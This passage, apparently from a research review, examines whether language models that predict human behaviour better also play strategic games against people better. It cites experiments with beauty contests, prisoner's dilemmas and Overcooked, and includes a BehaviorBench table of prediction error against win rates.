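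Researchers could separate these causes by giving the model the same forecast of how often a human and an AI counterpart will cooperate. If the model still treated them differently, its expectations about cooperation would not explain the difference.

Copies of the same model are a special case because a model's own choice is evidence of what its copy will choose. Ferraz and colleagues cite Meulemans and colleagues (2026), whose AI agents cooperated with similar counterparts in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for this reason. If a copy makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating earns 8s points on average and defecting earns 5s + 10(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s exceeds about 77%. In the usual argument for defecting, the counterpart's choice is independent of one's own. Predicting people better does not help resolve this disagreement.

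### People play differently against AIs

An AI player may also learn from the wrong human data, because people can play differently when they know they face an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes also compared how their 72 students played a three-player contest against two other students and against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The target was two-thirds of the average, and the winner received 3 pounds.

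The students' average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the chatbots, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Half the students chose a lower number against the chatbots, but more than a third chose a higher one, so their expectations of AIs differed. Of the 11 who chose zero against the chatbots, six said the models could reason their way to it. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that everyone would share the prize.

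The size of the effect is uncertain because every student played against people first and may have learned from thinking about the game. In one of the four sessions, the three-player contest against people came before all the others, which gave students the most opportunity to learn this way. Without that session, the difference in averages fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose by about as much, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the increase was only marginally significant.

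The students who expected sophisticated play from ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both 2023 models, were wrong, since both models chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. People may have different expectations of today's models.

For an AI player, the direction of the change matters more than its exact size. In a large group, the best guess is 19 if the average is 29, and 15 if the average is 23. A model calibrated on games among people would guess too high if people lowered their numbers because an AI was playing. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested one person against two models, so their averages may not apply to a group of people that includes one AI. The safest data come from people who face the same kind of opponent and know as much about it as the people the model will play.

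### Do better predictors win more against people?

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether training with a model of human behavior helps an agent cooperate with real people. Their agents, which were not language models, played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks have to work together to prepare and deliver soup. The researchers trained one model to imitate recorded human players, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. With real people, this agent generally did better than agents that had practiced with copies of themselves.

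In that study, the agent earned rewards for moves that worked well with a humanlike partner. A language model fine-tuned only to predict people gets no practice in responding to them. Cheng and colleagues did give their simulated prosecutors practice against humanlike courts, but the prosecutors never faced a human court.

BehaviorBench comes close to testing both prediction and play in language models. Huang and colleagues had 20 models play the beauty contest against recorded human players, with the averages of earlier rounds in the prompt. In a separate task, the models predicted a person's next number from that person's earlier ones. The table shows each model's average prediction error and how often it won the contest.

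| Model | Prediction error | Contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, a 14-billion-parameter version | 10.0 | 8% |
| GPT 4.1 | 10.6 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.1 | 6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 11.2 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.2 | 16% |
| Centaur | 15.5 | 4% |

The version of Socrates that predicted individuals best won less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose predictions were slightly worse. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 5 predicted equally well, but Opus 5 won twice as often. However, the target depends on the group's average, so playing well takes a slightly different skill from predicting one person's number. A 17% win rate is also more impressive in a larger group. An average player in a group of ten would win about 10% of the time.

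Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on behavioral data, which made the models' predictions of people more accurate. But the training included about 85,000 beauty contest examples in which the correct answer was a number that would have won. Any improvement in their play could therefore come from learning the winning numbers directly. To find out whether better predictions improve play, researchers would have to train a model only on what people chose and then test it against new opponents.

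Neither of the two closest studies isolates how correcting a model's predictions of people affects its play against them. Akata and colleagues measured play with live participants but did not correct GPT-4's predictions. Huang and colleagues corrected predictions but trained on winning moves at the same time.
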